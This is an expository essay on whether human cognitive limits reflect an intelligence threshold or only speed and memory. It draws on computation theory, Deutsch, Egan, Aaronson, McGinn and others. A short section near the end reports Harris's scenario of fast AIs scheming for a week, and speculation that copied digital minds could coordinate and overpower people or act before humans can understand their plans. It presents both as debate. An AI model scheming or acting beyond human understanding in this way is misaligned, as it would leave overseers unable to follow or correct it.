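# Are human cognitive limits a threshold of intelligence or a matter of processing speed?

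## The question and the terms it needs

Human cognitive limits are the bounds on what people can learn, work out and understand. Some are obvious, such as our inability to multiply two fifty-digit numbers in one second. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what causes such limits. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a mind far more capable than any human proves a theorem and explains the proof to a good mathematician. The explanation is patient and clearly written, and all her questions are answered, but after a year she still does not follow the proof. She may only need more time, another ten years or ten thousand, and a great deal of paper, or no amount of time may be enough because following the proof takes a different kind of mind.

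Part of the difficulty is that "smarter" can mean at least three things. One is processing speed, the number of mental or computational steps a mind does per unit of time. A mind a thousand times faster than a mathematician's does in a day what takes her nearly three years, but if speed is the only difference, she could in principle do all of it too. Another is working memory, the small store of items a person can reason about at one moment. Most people who try to multiply 4,387 by 6,952 in their heads lose the partial results before they can add them up, but succeed with a pencil. The third is method. Suppose two pupils are asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One does ninety-nine additions. The other, who may well be the slower thinker with the worse memory, notices that 1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on make fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and writes down 5,050.

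More time makes up for a lack of speed, and writing things down seems to make up for a lack of working memory. At least some methods can be taught. After one explanation, the first pupil can pair numbers too. The mathematician in the example therefore needs only time, unless some methods cannot be taught or some step of the proof has to be held in her mind all at once and does not fit.

### Two senses of "threshold"

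Writers on the subject often use "threshold of intelligence" to mean two different things. The first is a threshold of general intelligence, which is the level of ability, if one exists, at which a mind becomes able to acquire concepts in any domain. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan used the word in this sense when he said, in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), that humans "have already crossed a threshold" which puts them on an equal footing with any other being that reasons abstractly.

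A threshold for a concept is the least ability a mind needs to grasp that concept, however much time the mind has. The usual illustration comes from animals. As *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports, pessimists about human understanding argue that dogs and pigs will never understand prime numbers or the rules of chess, and that some concepts may be beyond humans in the same way.

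Someone who says "there is a threshold" may mean either that humans are past it or that they fall short of it. The two claims are not quite contradictory, because a mind might be able to learn something in every domain and still miss particular concepts within each. Neither sense of "threshold" refers to a score on an IQ test, which ranks a person against a population.

There are three main views on this question. The physicist David Deutsch, Egan and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hold, in different forms, that any smarter mind would differ from a human one only in speed and memory, so people with enough time and paper could follow whatever it found. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that the structure of the human mind prevents people from ever grasping some concepts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks humans are only just past the level that general reasoning requires, and that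 much higher levels are possible.

### Machines with and without a notebook

Those who think speed and memory are the whole difference rely on the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. The theory relies mainly on two imaginary machines.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, like the positions of a dial. It reads a row of symbols once, from left to right. At each symbol it moves to a state that depends only on its current state and that symbol. When the row ends, the machine's final state counts as a yes or a no. The machine cannot write anything down, so its state is its only record of what it has read, however long the row is. *Limitations of Finite Automata*, a set of lecture notes for a Boston University course (Poremba and Bun, 2026), gives the example of a machine that identifies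 rows of 0s and 1s ending in 01. It needs three states: one for a row that so far ends in 0, one for a row that ends in 01, and one for everything else.

The other machine, the Turing machine, is older. The mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, before electronic computers existed, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations. He modeled it on such a person working in a child's squared arithmetic book. The person takes in only a few squares at a time and can be in only a finite number of states of mind. At each step the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps passes into another state of mind. The Turing machine replaces the person with a mechanism that has a finite number of states, and the book with an endless tape of squares. At each step it reads one square, writes a symbol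 there, moves one square left or right and goes into its next state, all according to a finite table of rules. In effect it is a finite automaton with an external memory. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, likewise compares the internal states to the person's own limited memory and the tape to a notebook outside the head.

Turing deliberately built human limits into the model. He pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, but a person can find out by comparing them digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil. The limit on what a person can take in at once therefore only slows them down. Turing thought the same of limits on states of mind, because a person can avoid needing "more complicated states of mind" by writing more symbols on the tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's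 *Turing Machines*, the engineer Claude Shannon later proved that for every Turing machine there is another with only two internal states that does the same job. The two-state machine needs a larger stock of symbols, so the complexity moves from the states into the symbols and the rules for handling them.

Simulating a machine means working through its steps one by one to reach its output. Turing showed how to build a single machine that can simulate all the others. Its tape holds the other machine's table of rules, followed by a record of what is on that machine's tape, which square it is reading, and which state it is in. The universal machine finds the rule that fits this situation, writes out the next situation, and returns to the table. Simulating a different machine requires a different table on the tape but no new parts. A machine is Turing complete if it can simulate any other machine,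 and so can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

The definition assumes unlimited tape and time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some functions count as computable even though they may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A real laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so it is, strictly, a finite automaton with a vast number of states. Turing completeness also concerns only which answers a machine can reach, regardless of how it reaches them or how long that takes.

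Some tasks are impossible for any Turing machine, however fast. Turing proved, for instance, that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. If human minds and smarter minds both compute, this limit applies to both, so it cannot be what separates them.

### Nine depths of brackets

A small example shows how speed differs from memory. A row of brackets, such as (()()), is balanced if each opening bracket has its own closing bracket somewhere after it. Anyone checking the row from left to right has to keep track of the depth, the number of brackets still open.

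A finite automaton with eight states cannot correctly decide whether the brackets balance in every row that is nested up to eight deep. A row can begin with anywhere from zero to eight opening brackets, which gives nine depths, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose they are three and five. If three closing brackets are then added to each row, the first is balanced and the second still has two brackets open. But the machine's next state depends only on its present state and the next symbol, so it ends in the same state for both rows and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The argument works for any two depths that share a state, with just enough closing brackets added to balance the shallower row.

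Poremba and Bun prove the general rule that a finite automaton needs at least as many states as there are cases it has to tell apart. Adding a ninth state would let it distinguish nine depths of brackets, but not ten. *Irregular Languages* (2024), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, extends the argument to brackets of unlimited depth, which no finite number of states can handle.

Speed appears nowhere in this proof. If the eight-state machine reads a billion brackets a second, it gives its wrong answer sooner. (The proof does assume that the machine reads the row only once. The row is itself a written record, and for a machine that could go back over it the figure of nine would no longer follow.)

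A clerk with a pencil, a rubber and a notebook can check whether a row of brackets is balanced, working at one bracket a minute. The clerk draws a stroke for each opening bracket and rubs one out for each closing bracket. The row is unbalanced if there is no stroke left to rub out for a closing bracket, or if any strokes remain at the end. A row of eight opening and eight closing brackets takes sixteen minutes, and the clerk gets the right answer. The same routine works at a depth of nine thousand, as long as the paper lasts. The clerk never has to keep the depth in mind, only to see whether there is a stroke on the page.

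A notebook can sometimes make up for limited memory, but speed cannot. Offering the mathematician "more time" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether she can write things down. Even with unlimited years, she may be in the position of the eight-state machine if she has nothing to write on, while a notebook may put her in the position of the clerk.

The example does not settle whether a mind resembles either machine. A brain is finite, so the first description loosely fits it, but a brain can be in so many states that the proof sets no limit a person would ever meet. How much people can hold in mind at once has to be found by experiment. The comparison with the clerk is also shaky. Dresner insists that Turing's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute whatever a person can compute, is about calculating openly with symbols on paper, not about everything that goes on in a mind.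 Even if a person with enough paper can carry out any calculation, there may be things that person cannot understand. Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that other animals are limited in the way an adding machine is, while human thought, with its tools and culture, can be extended like a universal computer. They offer this as an analogy, and nobody has proved it.

### Describing a thing and picturing it

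The clerk can judge a row nine thousand brackets deep without any mental image of it. Boudry and colleagues have separate terms for getting something right and having a feel for it. Representational access is the ability to build a theory that describes some part of the world accurately, with or without an intuitive grasp of it. Imaginative understanding is a person's immediate, intuitive grasp of what the theory says.

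Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Its properties follow from a simple construction that joins each corner of one cube to the matching corner of an identical cube.

- **Corners:** two cubes have 8 each, which makes 16.
- **Edges:** two cubes have 12 each, and the joins add 8 more, which makes 32.
- **Square faces:** two cubes have 6 each, and each of the 12 pairs of matching edges now bounds a new square, which makes 24.

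Lengths are also easy to calculate. If the sides are 1 unit long, the longest diagonal is √2 in a square, √3 in a cube and √4, or 2, in a tesseract. A schoolchild can check all of this. But even mathematicians probably can't picture a tesseract the way almost anyone can picture a cube. They have representational access to it but seem to lack imaginative understanding.

Physics has weightier cases, such as quantum mechanics, which gives extremely accurate predictions but which even physicists find hard to make sense of. Imaginative understanding also comes in degrees. Boudry and colleagues point out that specialists in general relativity can acquire some feel for curved space-time after years of working with it. Time may therefore help with imaginative understanding too, though how much is an open question.

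This distinction applies to the mathematician. With enough paper she might check every line of the proof, find no error, and still have no sense of why the theorem is true. Whether she has followed the proof depends on which kind of understanding is meant, as does any claim that a concept lies above the human threshold. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn equivocates between the two kinds when he uses the word "understanding". They say people could have the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it. If they are right, being bewildered by a theory is evidence about the limits of imagination, but only weak evidence that the theory is out of reach.

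## The view that only speed and memory separate us from smarter minds

If being bewildered by a theory is only weak evidence that we can't understand it, perhaps we can understand any theory. On this view, a slow thinker with enough paper could follow anything a smarter mind worked out.

Greg Egan came to this view by comparing two computers he owned. In *Interview with Greg Egan*, he said that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Like Turing's tape, the disks hold whatever does not fit inside the machine, but using them takes time. Egan suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and have more facts at hand, but he expected them to reason with the same general-purpose tools as us. A patient human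 with "a very large notebook" could then understand whatever they told us.

Aaronson argued for much the same conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that technology would let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson had trouble with one idea in particular, that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. The same intuition, he wrote, would lead us to expect computers as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, and we know that this expectation is mistaken. Past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other one, and they differ only in how fast they do it. (Mathematicians can define stronger machines on paper, which simply receive the answers to questions that no Turing machine can settle, but nobody knows how to build one.)

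Aaronson then imagined a human who thinks ten thousand times as fast as we do. We would need a little over 27 years to think what that person thinks in one day. A historian who spent a fifty-year career following such a mind would get through less than two days of its thought, but she would understand what she covered. As Aaronson put it, we "could only understand history by playing it in extreme slow motion".

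The comparison with computers shows that the intuition that there are endless higher levels can be wrong, but the comparison applies to minds only if understanding a thought is like running a program. Aaronson also guessed in his post that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, but his point about comprehension does not depend on that guess.

Some defenders of the view also argue that the average person is closer, in the kind of thinking they can do, to the best possible mind of finite size than to a honeybee. Somewhere between bees and people, they say, brains became able to learn anything, and they take the use of language, mathematics and abstraction as the sign of this ability. No further change of that kind is possible, because nothing remains that such a mind is unable to learn. On this view, concepts that no human can grasp are merely too large for human working memory,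 and paper or a laptop gets around that limit. A superior mind would differ only in degree, by thinking faster and recalling more.

An obvious objection is that an insect's nervous system may also count as a universal computer. A reader commenting on Egan's interview argued that earthworms have neurons too, so in theory they should be able to understand us. Defenders answer that nobody can teach an ant to follow an arbitrary program, whereas people can learn to do it and invented the idea themselves. On this view, the ant lacks the software even if its hardware is universal. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on people being universal learners, rather than on their brains being universal computers. Turing proved that a universal machine exists by describing one, and nobody has given a comparable proof for a universal learner.

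Software also matters because one method can outperform another on the same hardware. A second reader of the interview noted that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka plays about 400 rating points better. With a gap that size, the stronger side can expect to score about ten points in every eleven games. Egan can accept this, since a method is a program and a person with a large enough notebook could carry out Rybka's program by hand. It would be a problem for his view if people could carry out some methods without ever coming to understand them.

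### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch gives the fullest version of this view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in several interviews. In one of these, *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects that AIs will never be fundamentally more intelligent than humans. Together, the book and this interview give an argument in four steps.

1. Brains are Turing complete, so they can run any program that another computer can.
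2. Every limit that a brain's hardware puts on thought is therefore a limit of speed or of memory.
3. People can add both. They already do so with pencils and computers, and if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. If something stayed beyond human understanding after all such additions, part of the world would have no explanation, and to believe that is to believe in the supernatural.

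Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that can be explained. His term for a being with this ability is a universal explainer.

One objection to the second step is that some thoughts need special equipment. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might comprehend things our brains are not built to understand. Deutsch answered a similar claim about love when he spoke to Patel. Suppose a certain part of the brain makes love possible, and somebody is born without it. That part is connected to the rest of the brain through electrical signals and changing concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, and the person who received it could then feel love. Deutsch thinks the same would hold for a part of the brain that supplied mathematical insight. On this account, an ordinary computer could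 do the computing that the supposed special equipment does.

### Running any program and explaining anything

Deutsch uses the phrase "jump to universality" for a change that takes a system from doing a few things to doing everything of a certain kind. A finite automaton makes this jump if it gains an endless tape to write on. An extra state would only let it handle one more level of nested brackets, but with the tape and a suitable table of rules it can run any program. He gave an everyday example in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the podcaster Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Fifty years ago, Deutsch said, a washing machine's electronics were a circuit board that could only run washing machines, but manufacturers now find it cheaper to buy a general-purpose chip and program it.

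Deutsch thinks the human mind made such a jump with explanations. Biological evolution can change a wing only a little at a time, and every version has to keep its owner alive. An engineer can think of paper wings and reject them the same morning. In *The Deutsch Files III*, the investor Naval (2024) asked whether this freedom comes from being universal. Deutsch agreed, saying that "we can get to any idea" and then criticize it.

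Deutsch distinguishes the ability to run any program from the ability to explain anything. A laptop can run any program, but it explains nothing. He told Pinker that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but it starts with almost no knowledge built in, and the real problem is to create that knowledge. When the neuroscientist Sam Harris (2016) asked him about other animals in *Surviving the Cosmos*, Deutsch guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge it would need to become a person, though only very fine surgery could put it there. On his account, then, a chimpanzee may have a universal computer for a brain without being a universal explainer.

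This leaves a gap in the argument. Its first step is about which programs a brain can run, but its conclusion is about what a person can understand. Deutsch also needs the program in human heads to be universal, and he has no proof that it is. *The Beginning of Infinity* allows that there might be intermediate levels between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, and only tentatively assumes that there are none. Deutsch also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AI capable of everything human thought can do) without a theory of what it is. The same is true of human thought, since nobody yet knows how people come up with new explanations.

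Deutsch still stresses the program over the hardware. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch accepted that as convincing evidence of general intelligence. But he denied that one can test for general intelligence as one tests software, because human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing what to care about. These remarks concern how to recognize a universal explainer and do not change his claim that its hardware could differ from ours only in speed and memory.

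### Is a finite brain universal?

A brain, like a laptop, has finite memory, so some programs will always be too large for it. Critics conclude that a limit on how much a mind can hold also limits the kinds of things it can understand, since a mind of fixed size cannot hold a theory larger than itself.

Deutsch answers that a real computer comes close enough to a universal machine. The one he was using to talk to Pinker had finite memory and would break down one day, but within those limits it behaved exactly as a universal machine would. He thinks the same of people. He doubts that thinking reaches the limits of the brain's capacity, because while he talks he makes no use of his ability to drive or play the piano. He gave Harris an example, with illustrative numbers, of an idea that would exceed that capacity. If a brain holds a hundred gigabytes and aliens have an idea that takes a terabyte,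 people could enlarge their brains to fit it.

This addresses storage but not working memory. A brain might store a hundred gigabytes and still be able to reason with only a few items at a time. Another reader of Egan's interview objected that conscious understanding requires a certain amount of "simultaneous modeling". This problem doesn't arise in Turing's model, because each step depends on only one square and one state. A notebook helps a person in the same way if every hard step of reasoning can be broken into easier ones. If some steps can't be, she can record their results in the notebook but still has to do them in her head. Deutsch's argument depends on every hard step being divisible in this way, and only experiments on people can show whether that is true.

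Time is limited as well. Deutsch mentions the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible trips, and a machine that checks a billion a second needs nearly two years. With 30 cities it needs about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Better methods than checking every trip can solve much longer lists, but Deutsch accepts that nobody will ever solve some of these problems, and he classes that as a limit of speed. In his conclusion, "given enough time" can therefore mean more time than there will ever be.

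Another worry is that people cannot wipe their brains and load new programs as they can with a computer, so some habits of thought may be permanent. Deutsch replied to Patel that the brain's genetic programs need not be fixed, since being inborn only means being there at the start. With Harris, he used the example of parachuting, where some people turn their inborn fear of heights into what makes the jump fun. The example shows that some inborn tendencies can change a great deal. But a person can notice a fear and work on it, while a built-in limit on which ideas occur to anyone would be much harder to notice.

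### Does the added hardware belong to the thinker?

Patel doubted that people could expand the memory and speed of their brains as easily as Deutsch supposed. Deutsch thinks people have been doing it for thousands of years. When he spoke to Harris, he counted writing and computers as additions to the brain, along with language, because it lets several people work on one problem. In his book he quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

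A critic can accept the remark and still ask who understands the result. Perhaps only the person and the pencil together do, an issue familiar from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Einstein himself seems to have understood what he worked out with a pencil. He wrote things down to catch his mistakes and save his memory, but the important points ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them. It is less clear who understands a proof so long that anyone checking it can keep only the current line in mind.

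Unlike a pencil and notebook, an implant could in principle enlarge working memory itself, rather than only make up for its small size. If the implant exchanges signals with the rest of the brain as brain tissue does, Deutsch's reply about love applies to it, and it is hard to see why it should count as less a part of the person than the tissue she was born with.

But the person who then understands has changed. Suppose an adult who knows some semiconductor physics could go back and explain it to himself at age five. The child could learn to move the symbols around correctly, but he would have no idea why he was doing it, and if he forgot a rule he could not work it out again. He would understand it only after growing up. If implants did for the mathematician what growing up does for the child, she could come to understand the proof, even though no explanation could have made her understand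 it as she was.

Egan and Deutsch therefore defend different claims, although people often cite them together. Egan thinks patience and a notebook are enough. Deutsch also allows changes to the brain, limited only by the laws of physics. If the mathematician failed with the notebook for ten thousand years but succeeded within a week of getting the implant, Egan's claim would be false, but Deutsch's could still be true. This makes Deutsch's claim safer, but also less informative about the limits of people as they are now.

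### From "inexplicable to humans" to "inexplicable"

The fourth step rules out any limit that more speed or memory could not remove. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls belief in such a limit "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He writes that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone, whose yearly return from the underworld was supposed to bring the spring.

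This does not follow as it stands. Chimpanzees cannot learn quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Similarly, something might have a good explanation that another kind of mind can grasp and ours cannot. We can go from "no human could ever explain it" to "it has no explanation" only if we already know that humans can explain everything that has an explanation, which is the conclusion Deutsch is arguing for.

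His better defense is about what makes a claim worth believing. He conceded to Patel that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. But he thinks that anyone who calls something impossible owes an explanation of why. Otherwise the same reasoning could support any claim, such as that Patel had just been replaced by a robot that would recite a prepared script for the next few minutes. People have established real limits through detailed arguments. Mathematicians, for example, proved that some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure can settle them, rather than concluding this because it seemed arrogant to expect otherwise.

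Deutsch adds that even a proven limit may not restrict understanding. If the laws of physics turned out to contain an undecidable function, physicists could call it f(x) and study its properties. They could not work out its values, so they would make fewer predictions, but they would still know what the law was.

This is a good reason not to declare a subject beyond human understanding just because it is baffling, but it does not show that we can understand every subject. A limit could also have the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for, with nothing supernatural about it. If some idea has to be held in mind all at once and is too big for human working memory, then people without implants cannot grasp it. Deutsch would answer that implants can fix that, and the dispute returns to whether someone with implants counts as one of us.

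Our record of success does not settle the matter either. If there were ideas that no human could think of, nobody could point to one. People would see only unsolved problems, which would look the same as problems that somebody will solve next year.

### What the view does not imply

Even if this view is right and people can understand everything a smarter mind understands, the smarter mind could still overwhelm them. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine AIs that are exactly as intelligent as we are but think a million times faster. If we left them to scheme for a week, they would have the equivalent of about 20,000 years to do it.

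Deutsch replied that before AIs do 20,000 years of thinking they will have done one year, and at that point we can still follow their ideas, adopt the good ones and argue against the rest. He also expected technology for speeding up human brains to arrive before AIs can get so far ahead within minutes. Harris asked what would happen if building the AI proved easier than connecting it to a brain. Deutsch found that order implausible, but his answer is a guess about which invention will come first, and the universality of computation has no bearing on it.

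Several people have replied to Egan that his view leaves room for a further advantage, which is that digital minds can be copied. A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be duplicated, whereas a trained digital mind can be copied as often as there are computers to run it. Every copy could work at the level of the best specialist in its field, and the copies might coordinate far better than any human organization does. History offers a partial comparison. The Industrial Revolution greatly increased the rate of economic growth, though the people who lived through it had the same kind of brain as their ancestors. Societies with better technology have often overpowered others whose members were just as capable of understanding that technology.

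Deutsch thinks such fears are exaggerated. When Naval raised the possibility of copying a mind a billion times, he answered that somebody has to pay for the hardware, since two copies sharing one computer each get half its memory and processing power. He therefore expects more minds and more creativity, but no explosion. In their conversation with Walker, he and Pinker also agreed that knowledge of the world depends on experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. These are reasons to expect slower change, but they do not show that the gap between such minds and ours would stay small, because computers get cheaper and a fast thinker can choose its experiments more carefully.

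Egan's exception for events in real time applies when people must respond to a faster mind's plan before they can understand it. At Aaronson's rate of ten thousand to one, people would need 27 years to work through the reasoning behind a plan that took the faster mind a day to make. If the plan calls for a response within a week, their ability to understand it eventually makes no practical difference.

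## The view that some concepts are closed to the human mind

Egan, Aaronson and Deutsch accept that people might need a very long time to catch up with a faster mind, but they think people could eventually understand anything it understands. Several philosophers and psychologists think some things will always be beyond human understanding. Critics call them the "new mysterians", a name the philosopher Owen Flanagan borrowed from a rock band. Their arguments differ, and so do some of their conclusions.

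### Structure, scope and evolution

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most general argument. He thought that every finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts which thoughts it can have, so there are bound to be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". Boudry and colleagues report that he dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent. The argument does not depend on how a mind came about, so it would also apply to an AI.

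Deutsch could reply that a universal computer also has a fixed structure, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, accepted that a small stock of basic operations is enough to build a computation of any complexity, but denied that this shows a learner could build it from experience. Even if simple parts are enough to make a system that understands grammar, a child may not be able to assemble one from what she hears. Similarly, a brain might be able to run the program for understanding a smarter mind's proof but be unable to acquire that program through any amount of teaching. Deutsch leaves this gap between being able to run any program and being able to explain anything.

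Fodor's argument has a gap too, because a structure can rule out some thoughts without putting any part of the world out of reach. A typewriter with English keys cannot print a Chinese character, but it can print a description of every stroke. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, warns against concluding too quickly that, because human nature constrains science, parts of the world are closed to us. People also pick up concepts from experts and instruments. Someone who has never studied physics can think about quarks by using the word as physicists use it, although she may understand very little about them.

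The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He thinks the mind's built-in structure gives it both its abilities and its limits. A child learns a language quickly from patchy evidence because she is born ready for languages of a certain kind, and the same readiness would make a very different kind of language hard for her to learn. Chomsky believes that a "science-forming faculty" similarly guides people toward some theories and away from others. A mind with no built-in structure would have no limits of this kind, but it would also achieve nothing. His example of a limited mind is the rat, which can learn many mazes but could not learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, even if it ran the maze faster.

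Chomsky calls the existence of such limits a truism, but it is less obvious how strict they are. An adult who could never pick up a strange language by ear might still work out its rules as a puzzle. So people who cannot learn something through a quick, inborn ability may still be able to learn it slowly.

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker argued that natural selection works with what is already available and does not favor abilities that fail to help an animal reproduce. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe at large, so he asked why we should expect the mind "to grasp all truths". In 2007 he wrote in *Time* that he would bet on this kind of explanation for our bafflement about consciousness, though he admitted that a genius not yet born might prove him wrong.

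His argument removes a reason to expect unlimited understanding, but it does not identify a limit. It could also have led to a bad prediction. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and noticed that humans had evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds. The aliens conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. Our biology has not changed much since then, and we now have good theories of both.

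### McGinn's definition of closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn names a particular subject that he thinks is closed to us and tries to explain why. He defines a type of mind, M, as cognitively closed to a property of the world, P, exactly when M's "concept-forming procedures", its ways of arriving at new concepts, could never give it a grasp of P. M is closed to a theory if those procedures could never lead it to understand the theory.

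Closure is therefore relative to a kind of mind. Monkeys may be able to grasp concepts that are closed to rats, and electrons exist even though monkeys cannot think about them. A mind may even notice that something needs explaining when the explanation is closed to it. McGinn imagines a mind that forms ideas only by copying what its senses present, as the philosopher David Hume thought ours do. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule.

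McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he argues that we cannot find that property by introspection or by studying the brain. Through introspection we observe our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. When we study the brain, we observe spatial properties, such as the shapes, positions and movements of its parts, and no property of that kind seems to explain an experience. Scientists can infer things they cannot see, but McGinn thinks they do it by extending what they can see. We get the idea of a molecule, for instance, by imagining something like an ordinary object but much smaller. He adds that we only ever need more physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain, and never the property that accounts for experience.

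McGinn later proposed a broader conjecture about how people understand anything. According to Boudry and colleagues, he holds that we break a thing into basic elements and find the laws by which they combine, a method he calls CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". For example, we can explain the liquidity of water by how its molecules hold together and slide past one another. McGinn thinks this method cannot work for consciousness, because conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in that sense. Boudry and colleagues object that the conjecture is speculative and has little connection with current cognitive science.

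In his 1989 paper, McGinn grants that our mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection. He uses this to imagine a mind, perhaps God's, that forms all its concepts without relying on either and could easily solve the mind-body problem. But if people already form some concepts this way, McGinn needs to explain why they could never form the one needed to solve the problem.

McGinn has not given up the view. Kuhn quotes him as calling the mystery "a bug in the human cognitive system" in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026. The philosopher Thomas Nagel is just as puzzled about consciousness. Nagel (1998) described his position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", because he takes our failure to understand consciousness as a sign that our present concepts are inadequate and that better ones may be possible.

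McGinn finds it comforting that the mystery lies in us and that nature contains no miracle. Fodor was not comforted. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's essays for the London Review of Books, he asked how an explanation that only God can understand differs from no explanation at all. His worry resembles Deutsch's charge that believing in such limits is believing in the supernatural. But the two would differ if some other mind could use the explanation, for instance to build a conscious machine and correctly predict what it would feel.

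### Closed without being difficult

In *Is the Problem of Consciousness Hard?*, McGinn separates objective difficulty, which depends on how complicated a thing is, from subjective difficulty, which depends on who is trying to understand it. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a closed concept as an extremely difficult one, further along the scale that runs from counting to quantum theory. The ability to feel pain appeared early in evolution and does not need an elaborate brain. Language came much later, in only one species, and looks far more complicated. Yet people find the basic workings of language easier to understand than pain. He compares this with flight, which is easy for a small insect and very hard for a human. In his view, consciousness may be quite simple and still impossible for us to understand.

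If McGinn is right, extra speed would not let us grasp a closed concept, because a faster mind of the same type would only go through the same concept-forming procedures sooner. Greater general intelligence would not be enough either. McGinn wrote that our descendants will still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts as we do.

Closure differs from a threshold of intelligence, since every mind above the threshold for a concept should be able to learn it. But a physicist born blind may know more about light than anyone alive and still not know what red looks like, which a sighted four-year-old knows. She cannot form that concept despite her ability. McGinn uses cases like hers to reject the idea that a rational mind able to form some concepts can, with enough effort, form all of them.

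Other well-known comparisons come closer to describing a threshold. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagined people who keep the mental age of nine all their lives. They could never understand the theory of relativity, but it would still be true even if nobody else existed. We may be in the same position with respect to truths that a more capable mind could grasp. Martin Rees makes a similar comparison with apes, which cannot understand quantum theory and do not know they are missing it. These examples suggest that we lack a higher level of ability, because an adult seems to have more of the same abilities as a child, and perhaps a human has more of the same abilities as an ape. Fodor wrote in his review that either we are not smart enough to explain consciousness or we are smart in the wrong way, which "maybe comes to the same thing". On McGinn's view these are different, since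 only the first could be fixed by making us smarter.

The children and the apes show that a mind can have limits it does not notice, but not that adult humans have such limits. Brierley, in a talk also called *The View from Nowhere*, accepts Nagel's argument, strictly speaking, but doubts that much follows from it. He holds that we can in principle come to know whatever affects us physically, directly or through instruments, and he is inclined to deny that anything else exists. But detecting a thing is easier than understanding it, and electrons also affect dogs, which cannot understand them.

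### Are humans general learners?

Some AI researchers have made a related claim about tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that human intelligence seems general to us only because we cannot imagine the tasks that lie outside our comprehension. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes him in support of a strict definition, on which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By that definition, humans are not general if some machine could learn even one task that no human could.

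Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who gives examples of tasks that humans are poorly suited to, including planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers and working in four dimensions. People are fairly good at finding a short round trip through a set of points, but much worse at finding the longest one. A simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point does better than they do.

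Most of these are limits of a person with no tools. Anyone who learned long multiplication can multiply ten-digit numbers on paper, and anyone who hears the farthest-point rule can follow it. Yampolskiy's examples include programs that recover passwords from the sound of typing, or estimate from a picture of the back of the eye whether someone smokes. People cannot do these things by listening or looking, but they may be able to understand how a program does them. He also suggests testing whether a task is impossible for any human to learn by estimating how fast people process information and showing that 120 years would not be enough to learn it. Egan could accept every result of this test, since it measures a limit of speed.

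LeCun's thought experiment is more like closure. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a device implanted at birth connects them in a fixed random order. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The scrambled signal contains the same information, but the brain's visual system is built to compare neighboring points, and the neighbors are now scattered. An artificial neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn equally well from either version, because its design doesn't depend on which points are neighbors. The same task can therefore be easy for one design and perhaps impossible for another.

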